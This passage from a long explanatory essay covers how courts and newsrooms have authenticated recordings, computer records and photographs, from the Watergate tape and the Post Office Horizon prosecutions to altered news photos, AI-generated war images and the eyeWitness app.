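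The panel also could not tell who had pressed the buttons, or why. Asked whether the erasure was deliberate, its spokesman, Richard Bolt, said only that if it was an accident, it must have happened five times, Time reported. Magnetic marks can show that a person stopped and restarted a machine, but identifying that person requires evidence about who had the tape. The American Spectator's *The 18½ Minute Gap in Watergate Recording* says the gap's origin was still unresolved 50 years later.

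The Audio Engineering Society's *"Watergate" and Forensic Audio Engineering* calls the panel's report the textbook of a new forensic technology, which examiners went on to use in many civil and criminal cases. Recovering the erased speech has proved much harder. In *Archivist Accepts Watergate Tape Panel Recommendations* (2003), the US National Archives describes asking five individuals and companies to recover speech from test tapes that staff had erased on Woods's machine. None recovered a word, so the archive never let them try the real tape.

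The examination depended on having the original tape and the suspected recorder. A copy would have kept the buzz but might have lost many of the magnetic marks, and it could not have shown whether the original had splices. The examination also took 300 days of expert work, which few litigants could afford.

### Section 69 and the presumption about computers

A computer record can be wrong even though nobody has forged it, and England had a special test to address this problem. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer printout was inadmissible as evidence of the facts in it unless the party offering it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the record inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault could not have affected the record.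 Somebody responsible for the computer usually signed a certificate confirming both.

Judges made the test easier to meet, as American judges had done with tape. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, a store detective searched the till rolls and found no record that the goods in the defendant's possession had been sold. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted the detective's evidence that the tills were working and did not require a computer expert.

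Even so, section 69 put sound evidence at risk. In the 1990s two motorists argued that their breath tests were inadmissible because the clock in the testing machine was wrong. A lower court agreed, but in 1997 the House of Lords ruled that a wrong clock did not matter if the machine measured alcohol correctly.

That year the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It pointed out that the section did nothing about people entering the wrong data, and that a company with a printout from somebody else's computer might have no way to certify the machine. It also relied on the view that most other computer errors were easy to detect. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000.

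The courts went back to an older common-law presumption about machines. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes it as a rebuttable presumption that a computer producing evidence was working correctly at the time. The court assumes this unless the defence brings some evidence of a fault, in which case the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

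### The Post Office prosecutions

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most local branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall it showed. Suppose a fault made Horizon record a £2,000 transfer of cash into a branch twice. The sub-postmaster would count £2,000 less in the till than Horizon showed. From inside the branch, this would look the same as theft by an assistant or a mistake at the counter. Fujitsu held the records that could reveal a duplicate entry.

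Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was in this position. Prosecutors accused her of stealing about £75,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more records of Horizon's faults and did not get what they needed, so her expert could only suggest ways the system might have failed. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that overturned hundreds more. The act left out people prosecuted by the government's benefits department. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels'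 over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and that reviews of their cases were still unfinished in July 2026.

It is hard to say how many of these convictions the presumption caused. The Court of Appeal mainly blamed the Post Office, which knew of serious questions about Horizon and failed to investigate them or tell the defendants. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, so no court tested the evidence against them. But the presumption made the Post Office's silence much more damaging. Defendants had to produce evidence of a fault before prosecutors had to prove anything about the computer, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. In *Biggins*, the American court had put the burden on the government for this reason.

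Keeping section 69 might not have protected the defendants. Fujitsu employees continued to use a version of its wording in their witness statements, declaring that the system had been working properly as far as they knew. A signed certificate gives little protection if the signer has not looked for faults, or if nobody shows the defence the fault records.

The presumption also rests on a computer's general reliability, but its reliability in the cases that reach court can be much lower. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches, 20 have a manager who steals, and the software creates a false shortfall in another 20, or 0.2 per cent. The computer is right about 99.8 per cent of branches, but prosecutors look only at those reporting a shortfall, and half of those have done nothing wrong.

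### Reform in England by 2026

On 21 January 2025 the government asked for views on whether to change the presumption. Announcing the review, the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warned against "a blanket 'no questions asked' acceptance" of digital evidence, according to Computer Weekly. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed that April. In September 2026 its page was still headed "Closed call for evidence", which the government's website normally changes when a department publishes its response. So the presumption was apparently still the law, more than six years after the High Court's findings about Horizon.

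Simply bringing back section 69 would be a poor solution. DIGIT, a technology news site, notes that a fraud prosecution can involve thousands of digital documents, and that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down. Digital evidence is also common in rape prosecutions. If a court excluded a victim's messages because nobody could certify the phone company's computers, a guilty person might go free for a reason unconnected with the messages. PROBabLE Futures' *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), by academics who study AI in criminal justice, treats both the old section and the presumption as outdated.

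In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Mason, sent the ministry a more promising proposal. A party relying on a computer system would first have to hand over its records of known faults, changes and security problems. If these raised doubts, or if the party had no proper records, only then would it have to prove that no fault could have affected the evidence. A shop with an ordinary till would have little to hand over, but the Post Office would have had to produce Horizon's fault records before asking a jury to trust its figures. The scheme still depends on an honest search for records, and no court has tested whether it would catch a prosecutor who hides them.

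### Digital photographs and *Lorraine v. Markel*

American lawyers had a similar argument about digital cameras. Witkowski (2002), in *Can Juries Really Believe What They See?*, argued that courts needed a new way to authenticate digital pictures. Anyone could alter one with ordinary software, and because every copy of a file is identical, there was no equivalent of a film negative to check it against. Even an unaltered picture could mislead, because cameras discarded detail to save disk space and viewing software then estimated what was missing. Witkowski warned that this could make a wound look worse or add bruises that did not exist.

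*Authentication of Digital Photographs Under the "Pictorial Testimony" Theory*, a reply in the *Florida Bar Journal*, said that a skilled technician could also alter a film photograph and make a new negative from the result. It argued that the ordinary vouching rule was enough because the other side could still cross-examine the witness. Courts took this view too. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Georgia said it knew of no authority for treating pictures differently because they came from a digital camera.

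The reply was right that people trusted film too much, but it did not address the difference in cost. A rule that relies on the opponent to expose fakes works less well when more people can make them. The reply itself advised lawyers to log everything that happened to a picture after it left the camera, though the rules did not require a log.

The best-known American decision on digital evidence is *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007). Lightning had struck a yacht belonging to Jack Lorraine and Beverly Mack, and they disagreed with their insurer, Markel, about how much of the hull damage it had to pay for. Both sides asked Paul Grimm, a federal magistrate judge in Maryland, to decide the case without a trial, and both attached emails they had not authenticated. Grimm denied both requests but allowed the parties to try again, and he wrote an opinion of about 100 pages explaining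 how to authenticate digital evidence.

Grimm applied the existing rules of evidence rather than inventing a special test. He explained how lawyers should establish whether an item was relevant, authentic, hearsay, an original or acceptable copy, and unfairly prejudicial. To show that an email was authentic, a lawyer could call someone who had sent or received it, point to details that only the supposed writer would know, or use the file's hash value and the data stored with it. The opinion became a standard guide for lawyers. It also showed how careless they had been, since the lawyers on both sides of the case, a dispute over a boat, had left out the simplest step.

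### Why the rules committee refused a special digital rule

In 2014 the federal rules committee considered writing special rules for emails, texts and social media posts, and decided not to. Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, gives the reasons in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The existing rules were flexible enough, and new ones would overlap with them and cause confusion. A list of factors might mislead judges into giving every factor the same weight. And because a federal rule takes at least three years to make, the technology might be gone before the rule took effect. Capra called this "the MySpace problem", after the social network that Facebook overtook.

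The history of the tape test supports the worry about lists. Judges repeatedly had to explain that the seven factors were only guidelines, and in *Belt* they were still arguing about how to apply the requirement for a competent operator to a camera that had no operator.

Capra, who advises the committee, thinks later cases proved its decision right. In one, prosecutors linked a Facebook account to a defendant named Larry Recio through his name, an email address, more than 100 photographs of him and a birthday greeting. In another, the defendant was quadriplegic, but a witness had seen him use Facebook and recognised his way of writing. Courts also dismissed claims that an account had been hacked unless the opponent offered something to support them. These decisions show that judges could apply the old rules without much trouble, but nobody checked a sample of admitted messages against what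 had really happened, so we don't know how often the judges were right.

### Certifying a picture from a phone

The committee did propose two narrower changes, which took effect in December 2017. Rule 902(13) allows written certificates for the output of electronic systems, and Rule 902(14) allows them for copied data. Neither rule changes what the proponent has to prove.

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord after her ceiling collapses. Her phone contains a picture of water coming through a crack, dated a week before the collapse, and the landlord denies there was ever a leak. The tenant's lawyer gives the phone to an examiner, who writes down its serial number and cuts off its network connections so that nobody can change or wipe it remotely. The examiner then copies its contents and computes a hash value for the copy.

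A phone keeps writing to its own memory while it is on, so a second full copy made ten minutes later will probably have a different hash value even if nothing is wrong. But the picture file should not have changed, so the examiner copies it from the phone twice and checks that both copies have the same hash value. With SHA-256, a common method, the value is a string of 64 letters and digits.

She then signs a certificate stating her qualifications, what she did and the hash values she found. Before the trial, the lawyer gives the landlord written notice and a chance to inspect the picture and certificate. The landlord's own expert can compute the hash value of the court exhibit. If it matches the one in the certificate, the two sides have no reason to argue about whether someone altered the picture between the phone and the courtroom, and the examiner doesn't have to come to court to testify.

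This proves only that the exhibit is an exact copy of a file that was on the phone when the examiner copied it. A friend might have sent the tenant the picture, or it might show a different ceiling. The date may come from the phone's clock, which a user can reset, and editing software can change the date. The hash values would match even if the tenant had made the picture with an AI program after the collapse and saved it to her phone.

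Someone therefore still has to connect the picture with the leak. The tenant could testify that it shows her ceiling that morning, or a plumber could find old water damage in the same place. If she had typed "landlord refuses to fix this" under the picture, the certificate would not overcome a hearsay objection to those words.

A landlord who cannot afford an expert may not know how to question the certificate. The risk is greater with a certificate under Rule 902(13), because it can cover the accuracy of a system and not just of a copy. A Fujitsu employee who believed Horizon was reliable could have signed one honestly, even though the system was faulty.

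### The proposal to abolish Rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 901(b)(9) is the federal rule closest to section 69, because it refers to evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. Unlike section 69, it is optional, so a proponent can authenticate a computer record in another way. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried thinks it does not belong among the authentication rules and wants to abolish it.

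*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined what would happen if the rule were repealed. Its search of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 found only 19 that dealt with authentication under the rule, and the proponent had used the rule in only two of them. Most of the opinions also discussed testimony from a witness with knowledge, which could often authenticate the same evidence. Nearly all the cases involved phones, computers, tracking devices and similar electronics, rather than the simple machines, such as electric scales, that the committee's reporter had worried about.

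The essay concludes that abolition might cause little disruption. That is plausible, but written opinions are a poor measure of how often lawyers use a rule, because there is usually no opinion if the parties agree about a printout or nobody challenges a certificate. The 19 cases also show courts using the rule to ask useful questions. One judge refused to approve in advance a set of spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

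Abolishing the rule would be safe only if judges had to consider accuracy under another rule. A Post Office employee could truthfully swear that a printout came from Horizon, and the printout would be authentic under Rule 901(a) even if every figure on it was wrong. Imwinkelried's approach would require the proponent to persuade the judge that the system worked, which is a stricter standard than the present rule sets. If the committee abolished the rule without adopting that standard, defendants would lose one of their few opportunities to question the computer's accuracy. In November 2025 the committee called the provision "an odd fit" among the rules on authenticity, but decided against abolishing it without more study.

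## Altered photographs and forged documents in the news

In court, the opposing side can object to a photograph before the jury sees it. A newsroom has no opposing side, so mistakes usually come to light after publication. News organisations have relied instead on rules about what their staff may do to a picture, and on dismissing people who break them. They tightened many of these rules after scandals.

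Altering a picture also became much easier. In 1982 it took computer equipment that few publishers owned. By 2003 a photographer could do it on a laptop in a war zone, and by 2026 anyone could generate a news picture by typing a description.

### Two magazine covers

For its February 1982 cover, *National Geographic* chose a photograph by Gordon Gahan of a camel train in front of the pyramids at Giza. The photograph was horizontal and the cover was vertical, so staff moved the pyramids closer together. Gahan saw the printed cover and complained, according to the Bronx Documentary Center. The editor, Wilbur Garrett, replied that the change merely gave a new point of view, as if Gahan had stood a few feet to one side. But if Gahan had actually moved, everything in the frame would have lined up differently, and he would have had to accept whatever he saw from there.

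National Geographic's alteration misled nobody about anything important, but readers were angry that the magazine had altered the photo at all. Susan Goldberg, a later editor, wrote in the magazine that they were right and that it is now "never OK" to alter a photo there.

*Time* had a more serious problem in June 1994, after the Los Angeles police released a mug shot of O. J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murdering his ex-wife and her friend. According to Time's *To Our Readers* (1994), the magazine asked the artist Matt Mahurin to turn it into a cover portrait. According to The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994), his version had darker skin and stubble, a blurred face and a lighter background. *Newsweek* put the same mug shot on its cover without darkening it, so anyone at a newsstand could see the difference.

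*Time* said it had intended no racial message, and quietly replaced the newsstand copies with ones that used the unaltered picture, according to the Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ*. It had labelled the portrait an illustration, but only on an inside page, as Poynter (2020) points out. A label protects only the readers who see it with the picture, and someone walking past a newsstand would have seen only what looked like a police photograph.

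The Associated Press (AP), which supplies pictures to thousands of news outlets, already had a written digital policy in 1990, according to Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013). Under the policy, which Nieman Reports reprinted, the content of a photograph "will NEVER be changed or manipulated in any way". The AP allowed only the usual darkroom techniques, such as cropping and lightening or darkening parts of a print.

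### Brian Walski's two frames

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Brian Walski of the *Los Angeles Times* photographed a British soldier directing civilians to take cover near Basra. He took two frames moments apart, combined parts of them on his computer to improve the composition, and sent the result to Los Angeles with 12 other pictures. His paper and the *Hartford Courant* ran it on their front pages on 31 March, and the *Chicago Tribune* used it on an inside page.

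A *Courant* employee noticed that several civilians in the background of Walski's photograph appeared twice. The American Journalism Review describes how Colin Crawford, the director of photography in Los Angeles, reached Walski by satellite phone and fired him after he admitted combining two frames. The Los Angeles Times' *Editor's Note* told readers what Walski had done, and the paper printed both original frames beside the composite.

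The composite combined real photographs to show a moment that never happened. Printing the originals was a good remedy, because readers could judge how much the change mattered. The case also showed how little an editor could be expected to catch. Thom McGuire of the *Courant* had gone through about 500 pictures the night before publication, according to Poynter (2003), and an editor working at that speed would not count the people in the background.

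### Adnan Hajj and the purge at Reuters

In August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer in Beirut, sent Reuters a picture of smoke rising over bombed buildings. He had used software to add more smoke. Garry Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor, said in Utah Public Radio's *Reuters Retracts Altered Beirut Photo* (2006) that a colleague had looked at the picture, coded it and sent it to clients.

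A post on the blog Little Green Footballs questioned the smoke. A Reuters photographer in Canada read the post and alerted the agency's editors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos*. Press Gazette's *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006) reported that Reuters then found a second altered picture, of an Israeli jet over southern Lebanon, in which Hajj had increased the flares from one to three. Hershorn thought Hajj had wanted a better picture and was not trying to make a political point. That may be true, but the added flares still gave readers false information about the attack.

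Reuters stopped working with Hajj and removed all 920 of his photographs from its database, although it had found only two altered ones. Its global picture editor, Tom Szlukovenyi, called this a precaution and acknowledged that the two had undermined trust in the rest, according to Fox News' *Reuters withdraws pictures doctored by photographer*. Removing them all made sense for a company that sells pictures under its own name, because it could not quickly prove that the other 918 were genuine. But if most of them were, Reuters also removed evidence about the war. An archive would probably have kept the pictures with a warning, as the National Archives at Kew did with its forged wartime papers.

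Reuters also ordered its most senior picture-desk editor to review every image of the conflict before transmission, according to a statement reposted in The Sanity Ranch's *Reuters pulls all Adnan Hajj pics* (2006). It later issued detailed rules on Photoshop, the standard editing program, and arranged for Adobe, the program's maker, to train its editors, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*.

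### Which edits the agencies allow

The table compares the Associated Press (AP) rules in *Telling the Story* with the picture guide in an archived Reuters handbook. A raw file is the data a camera records before anyone processes it into a finished picture.

| Edit | AP | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Allowed | Allowed |
| Making areas lighter or darker | Minor changes only | Subtle changes only; anything visible in the raw file's shadows must stay visible |
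| Changing colour | Normal toning | Minor correction |
| Removing marks | Sensor dust and scratches on scanned film | Sensor dust |
| Sharpening | No specific limit | Whole picture only, at fixed settings |
| Blurring a background | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Adding or removing people or objects | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Reuters guide warns that materially altering a picture "will lead to dismissal". The agency's newer *Standards & Values* says only that adding to or taking away from the reality of an image may lead to disciplinary measures, including dismissal.

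Some of these rules forbid harmless changes. AP does not let photographers remove red-eye, the glow a flash causes in people's pupils. In 2011 it stopped using a photographer who had removed his own shadow from a picture, according to PetaPixel's *AP Sacks Photographer for Cloning His Shadow Out of an Image* (2011). The shadow had no news value, and losing a job over it seems harsh. But with such a strict rule, an editor on deadline never has to argue about which objects matter.

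*Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), a study for World Press Photo, found that media organisations around the world largely agreed on the rules. They all prohibited adding or removing content in news pictures, and they allowed "minor" adjustments but not "excessive" ones. The rule on adjustments is much harder to apply. A photographer can darken a background until a man standing in it disappears, without deleting anything. Both agencies forbid this, but neither gives a number for how dark is too dark. The handwriting examiners in *Starzecpyzel* had no numerical standard either. Reuters at least gives its editors the raw file to compare with the picture.

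The rules also cover things that examining the file would not reveal. For example, if a photographer placed a child's toy in the rubble and photographed it, the file would show no sign of alteration. Reuters photographers may not direct people or move objects on a news assignment, and their captions must say if an army or government escorted them.

### Checking pictures against the camera's files

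*National Geographic* now requires all contributors to submit their raw files, according to Marketplace (2016). World Press Photo, which runs the best-known contest in photojournalism, made a similar demand in 2015 of photographers who reached the penultimate round, British Journal of Photography reported in *Image manipulation hits World Press Photo*.

To check a World Press Photo contest entry for alterations, a technician lines up the picture with the original file on a screen and flips between the two, which makes any addition or deletion easy to see. Lars Boering, who ran the organisation, described the process in All About Photo's *What Happened at the World Press Photo Contest*.

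Time reported that the jury rejected 20 per cent of the entries at that stage. World Press Photo told iMediaEthics that the figure was 22 per cent (*World Press Photo Entries*, 2015). An early version of the iMediaEthics story treated the 20 per cent as a share of all entries and had to be corrected. The jury rejected so many sports stories that it awarded two prizes in that category instead of the usual three.

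The share in 2014 had been 8 per cent. Boering said the technicians checked only suspicious-looking pictures that year but every picture in 2015, so the rise doesn't show that cheating more than doubled. In 2016 the contest disqualified 16 per cent of 174 finalists, or about 28, according to Time's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest*. The drop could mean the checks were deterring people, but two years of figures aren't enough to tell.

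These percentages are also a poor estimate of how many newspaper pictures are altered. Photographers choose their most striking work for a contest, and may edit it again before entering. The contest also defines manipulation strictly. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* includes removing a small object, a shadow or a spot of reflected light. Even so, the 2015 figure is better evidence than any list of scandals, because technicians checked every picture in a group instead of waiting for somebody to complain. No news agency seems to have published a similar check of its own pictures.

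The contest soon had a case that the technicians could not have caught by comparing a picture with its raw file, because the photographer had given a false location. Giovanni Troilo won a first prize for a series on the Belgian city of Charleroi, but he had taken one of the pictures in Molenbeek, in Brussels. World Press Photo withdrew the prize, as British Journal of Photography's *World Press withdraws more images* reported.

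### The CBS memos

On 8 September 2004, two months before the US presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* presented memos that appeared to come from the files of Jerry Killian, George W. Bush's late commander in the Texas Air National Guard. The memos supported the claim that Bush had received special treatment during the Vietnam War.

CBS had only copies, so nobody could test the ink or paper, whereas scientists could examine the physical volumes of *Stern*'s Hitler diaries. The copies came from Bill Burkett, a former Guard officer, who later admitted lying about who had given them to him. He then named a woman whom CBS could not find, so by Jenkinson's standard the documents had no line of custody.

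Within hours, bloggers argued that the memos looked like they had been typed on a modern word processor. Charles Johnson, whose blog Little Green Footballs would question the smoke in Hajj's photograph two years later, typed one of the memos in Microsoft Word on its standard settings and got an almost exact match. Like Mabillon, the bloggers were asking whether the office that supposedly produced the documents could have made them at the time. Their evidence was strong, although blurred copies left some room to argue about the type.

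CBS defended the story for almost two weeks before conceding that it could not prove the memos were real, according to TVWeek. It then appointed an independent panel of Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of AP. TV Technology's *CBS News violated its own principles in Bush guard service story* lists some of the ten "serious defects" that the panel identified in its January 2005 report. No document examiner had clearly authenticated any of the memos. The programme had claimed that an expert had authenticated them, but he had authenticated only one signature on one memo. Managers had also failed to look into the source's background.

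A signature is especially weak evidence on a photocopy. A forger can cut a genuine signature from a letter, paste it under a new memo and copy the result, much as John Drewe did with dealers' letterheads. An expert could correctly judge the signature genuine even though the memo is fake.

According to PBS (2005), the panel partly blamed a new management team and the staff's great deference to the producer and the anchor. CBS dismissed the producer, Mary Mapes, and asked three executives to resign. The president of CBS News, who had urged caution before the broadcast, kept his job.

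The panel did not determine whether the memos were forged, and Goodale (2005) criticized its work in *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather*. But CBS had told viewers that the memos were authentic, and it needed good grounds for that claim even if no one later proved them fake.

### The Princess of Wales and the withdrawal notice

On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was the first official picture of her since abdominal surgery nearly two months earlier, and people online were speculating intensely about her health. AP and other agencies distributed the photograph, but within hours AP withdrew it, and Getty Images, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Britain's PA followed, according to Poynter (2024).

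AP's editors noticed that part of Princess Charlotte's left hand did not line up in a photo of the Princess of Wales, The Hill's *News agencies retract photo of Kate, Princess of Wales* reported. The agency sent clients a "photo kill", a notice to remove a picture from their systems. It told them that the source appeared to have manipulated the image and that it would not send a replacement, according to Melley's *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo*. The princess then apologised for the editing, DW's *Kate photo* reported.

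A kill notice reaches subscribers quickly, but it cannot recall copies that people have already saved or shared. In this case it also increased the speculation. The palace refused to release the unedited photograph, so the agencies could not compare the two versions as World Press Photo does. If the changes were as trivial as the palace implied, releasing the original would have been the easiest way to show it.

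Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, said the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source, according to *Kate Middleton photo fallout* (Kindelan, 2024). AP had taken a similar step in 2008, when it stopped using the Pentagon's pictures after receiving a digitally altered portrait of Ann Dunwoody, the US Army's first female four-star general, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. An editor at a Texas newspaper had spotted the alteration. Such bans put pressure on press offices, but they also leave readers without pictures that may exist nowhere else.

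An official picture is much easier to check when independent photographers were present. In September 2026 President Trump shared an image of Xi Jinping's arrival in Washington that appeared to have been processed with an AI program, according to AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI*. News agencies had had no photographer with the princess and her children, but they had their own photographs of the Washington ceremony, which showed Trump grimacing as a bomber flew overhead.

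### Generative AI and the SalamPix pictures

The agencies extended their old rules to generative AI. AP's August 2023 guidance, quoted by Poynter (2023), forbids staff to use AI to add or remove anything in photos, video or audio. AP may still distribute an AI-generated illustration that is the subject of a story if the caption identifies it as AI-generated. Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni told a conference covered by Press Gazette that the agency does not generate any pictures or video with AI. Getty Images' *Editorial Standards* bans AI editing tools in news pictures, with a narrow exception for retouching staged portraits. The rules for text are looser. AP permits AI-drafted translations, summaries and headlines, which a journalist then edits, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*.

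These rules cover "enhanced" pictures as well as invented ones. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) reported for AFP that people had used AI to sharpen real photographs from that year's war with Iran, including one of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man. Such software adds details the camera never recorded, and a viewer cannot tell which parts of a face or uniform it generated.

But an agency's rules bind only its own staff, and agencies also sell pictures from other suppliers. In early 2026 the Iranian agency SalamPix supplied fake war photographs to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them to three German picture databases, and *Der Spiegel* and many other outlets published them. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) admit in *Fact check* that their employer, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, also published the pictures.

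Kaptur's *A Question of Trust*, by the picture-industry consultant Paul Melcher, describes how the fakes were discovered. The Belgian agency Belga sent a warning, and the Dutch agency ANP examined the files and blocked about 1,000 SalamPix pictures. *Der Spiegel* hired the forensics company Neuramancer, which judged three of five suspect pictures likely to be AI-generated and found traces of an AI image tool in a fourth. An Iranian photographer later admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without saying where they came from.

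Some of the fakes had obvious faults. In a street scene from Tehran, the writing on a wall was not in any language, and a supposed gunman wore two different shoes. Baig and Kietzmann also found deformed hands in a SalamPix picture supposedly taken in November 2022, so at least one fake may have gone unnoticed for more than three years.

Editors missed these signs partly because they receive so many pictures. Deutsche Welle gets an average of 140,000 a day from agencies. Looking at each for ten seconds would take nearly 390 hours, or about 49 eight-hour shifts. Agencies therefore check a supplier once and then mostly trust what it sends.

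German law supports this arrangement through "agency privilege", which generally lets a publisher rely on a recognised agency until the publisher has a concrete reason for doubt. This rule resembles the English presumption that computers work properly, and it has a similar weakness. The publisher may have no reason to doubt a picture because the only people who know where it came from work several companies back in the supply chain.

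Melcher thinks the system mostly works because people have almost always caught the fakes in the end, but nobody can count the ones they missed. He also says the checks hold for about 99.9 per cent of images, but gives no count to support the figure. Even if it is right, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 60 bad pictures a day at ANP, which handles around 60,000.

He cites a better figure from a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hanover. The survey of 534 people in the industry found that 23.6 per cent of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6 per cent a year earlier. The true share is probably higher, because outlets can report only the mistakes they know about.

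Some German magazines have reportedly asked agencies to accept full liability for any fake. Melcher, who has worked for picture agencies, objects that publishers would then stop checking. That is a real risk, but the agency that first receives a picture can most easily ask who took it and demand the original file. It would make sense for that agency to carry more of the liability than a magazine that bought the picture from the fourth company in the chain.

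### Trust in pictures and trust in news

None of the organisations in these scandals seems to have measured whether readers believed its pictures more after it changed its rules. The long-running surveys measure trust in news in general. Gallup found that 54 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 2003. That share fell to 44 per cent in September 2004, in a poll taken days after the CBS broadcast, and recovered to 50 per cent a year later. The CBS story may have contributed to the fall, but so may the bitter election campaign and the press's earlier mistakes about Iraqi weapons.

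By September 2025 Gallup's figure was 28 per cent, down from 72 per cent in 1976. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, found in 2025 that 40 per cent of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time, about the same as in the previous two years. Stricter picture rules did not stop the long American decline, but there was no reason to expect them to, since a person can think a newspaper is biased and still believe its picture of a flood. Much of the decline is among Republicans, who object to political coverage far more than to retouched photographs.

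Nearly three quarters of US respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2025 report worried about whether the news they saw online was real, according to *Reuters launches campaign promoting trusted news in era of misinformation*. The question covered news of every kind, including text, and people who worry about fakes in general may not doubt a particular agency's photograph.

Experiments suggest that admitting a mistake can lower trust. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues found that corrections to news stories made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon similarly found that Americans, on average, trusted news less when a label said that AI had produced it, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate. Both experiments concerned news stories rather than photographs, so they give only a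 rough idea of how people react to a kill notice or a correction under a picture.

If pictures work the same way, the *Los Angeles Times* probably lost some readers' trust by printing Walski's two frames next to his composite. Saying nothing would probably have kept more of that trust, but it would have left those readers believing in a scene that never happened.

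## Phone footage of atrocities and its chain of custody

A news agency can refuse a picture if it cannot reach the photographer, but a war crimes prosecutor has less choice. The only recording of a killing may be a video that a stranger filmed on a phone and posted online years before any investigation began. By then, the file has usually lost the record of where it came from. Phones save the time, place and device with a recording, but many messaging apps and social networks strip out this metadata. Other people download the video, trim it, add a caption and post it again. An investigator may find a copy many reposts removed from the original and not know who filmed it.

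Deceiving people with footage of atrocities takes no skill, because a real video with a false caption is often enough. For *New evidence, new challenges*, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) interviewed 12 judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes and crimes against humanity. One judge recalled a television channel broadcasting footage from Syria that was mislabelled as coming from Ukraine.

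### The eyeWitness app

In 2015 the International Bar Association launched eyeWitness to Atrocities, a phone app that starts the chain of custody at the moment of recording. The app looks much like an ordinary camera, but while the user films, it also records the GPS coordinates, the date and time, the phone's movements, and nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. The masts and networks help verify the coordinates, because someone who fed the phone a false location would also have to fake the surrounding signals.

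The eyeWitness to Atrocities app computes a hash value for each file and stores the file in a secure gallery. The system checks the hash again when the file is uploaded. The legal information company LexisNexis stores an encrypted copy, and the system logs who opens it and when (International Bar Association, *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence*, 2025).

The app creates its hash value at the time of recording, while a certificate like the one for the tenant's phone covers only the time after an examiner copied the phone. But a matching hash cannot show whether people staged the scene. A user could also film a screen playing another video, although the coordinates would still give the screen's location.

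### The Congolese trial of 2018

In 2012 a rebel militia, the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda, attacked the villages of Kamananga and Lumenje in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The attackers killed 48 people, according to TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019). Six years later a military court tried two of the militia's commanders. It was the first court to admit photographs taken with the eyeWitness app, according to Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*, an account by lawyers who worked on the case.

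The app did not exist in 2012, so its images could not show the attacks. TRIAL International's *Opening of a trial for crimes against humanity and war crimes* describes how documentation teams gathered audiovisual material on missions in 2017 and 2018 to complete an earlier investigation, in which 139 victims and witnesses had testified. The court also watched a video of a mass grave. In *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes*, Guy Mushiata, who worked for TRIAL International in the country, says the atmosphere in the room changed dramatically.

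On 21 September 2018 the court sentenced both commanders to life in prison for murder and torture as crimes against humanity. It also ordered them to pay damages, including $25,000 for each murder victim, according to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*. With so many witnesses, the court might well have convicted them without the app. A photograph of a grave with reliable coordinates can support a villager's account of where the bodies lie, but it cannot show who ordered the killings. The lawyers write that photographs and video will never be enough for a conviction.

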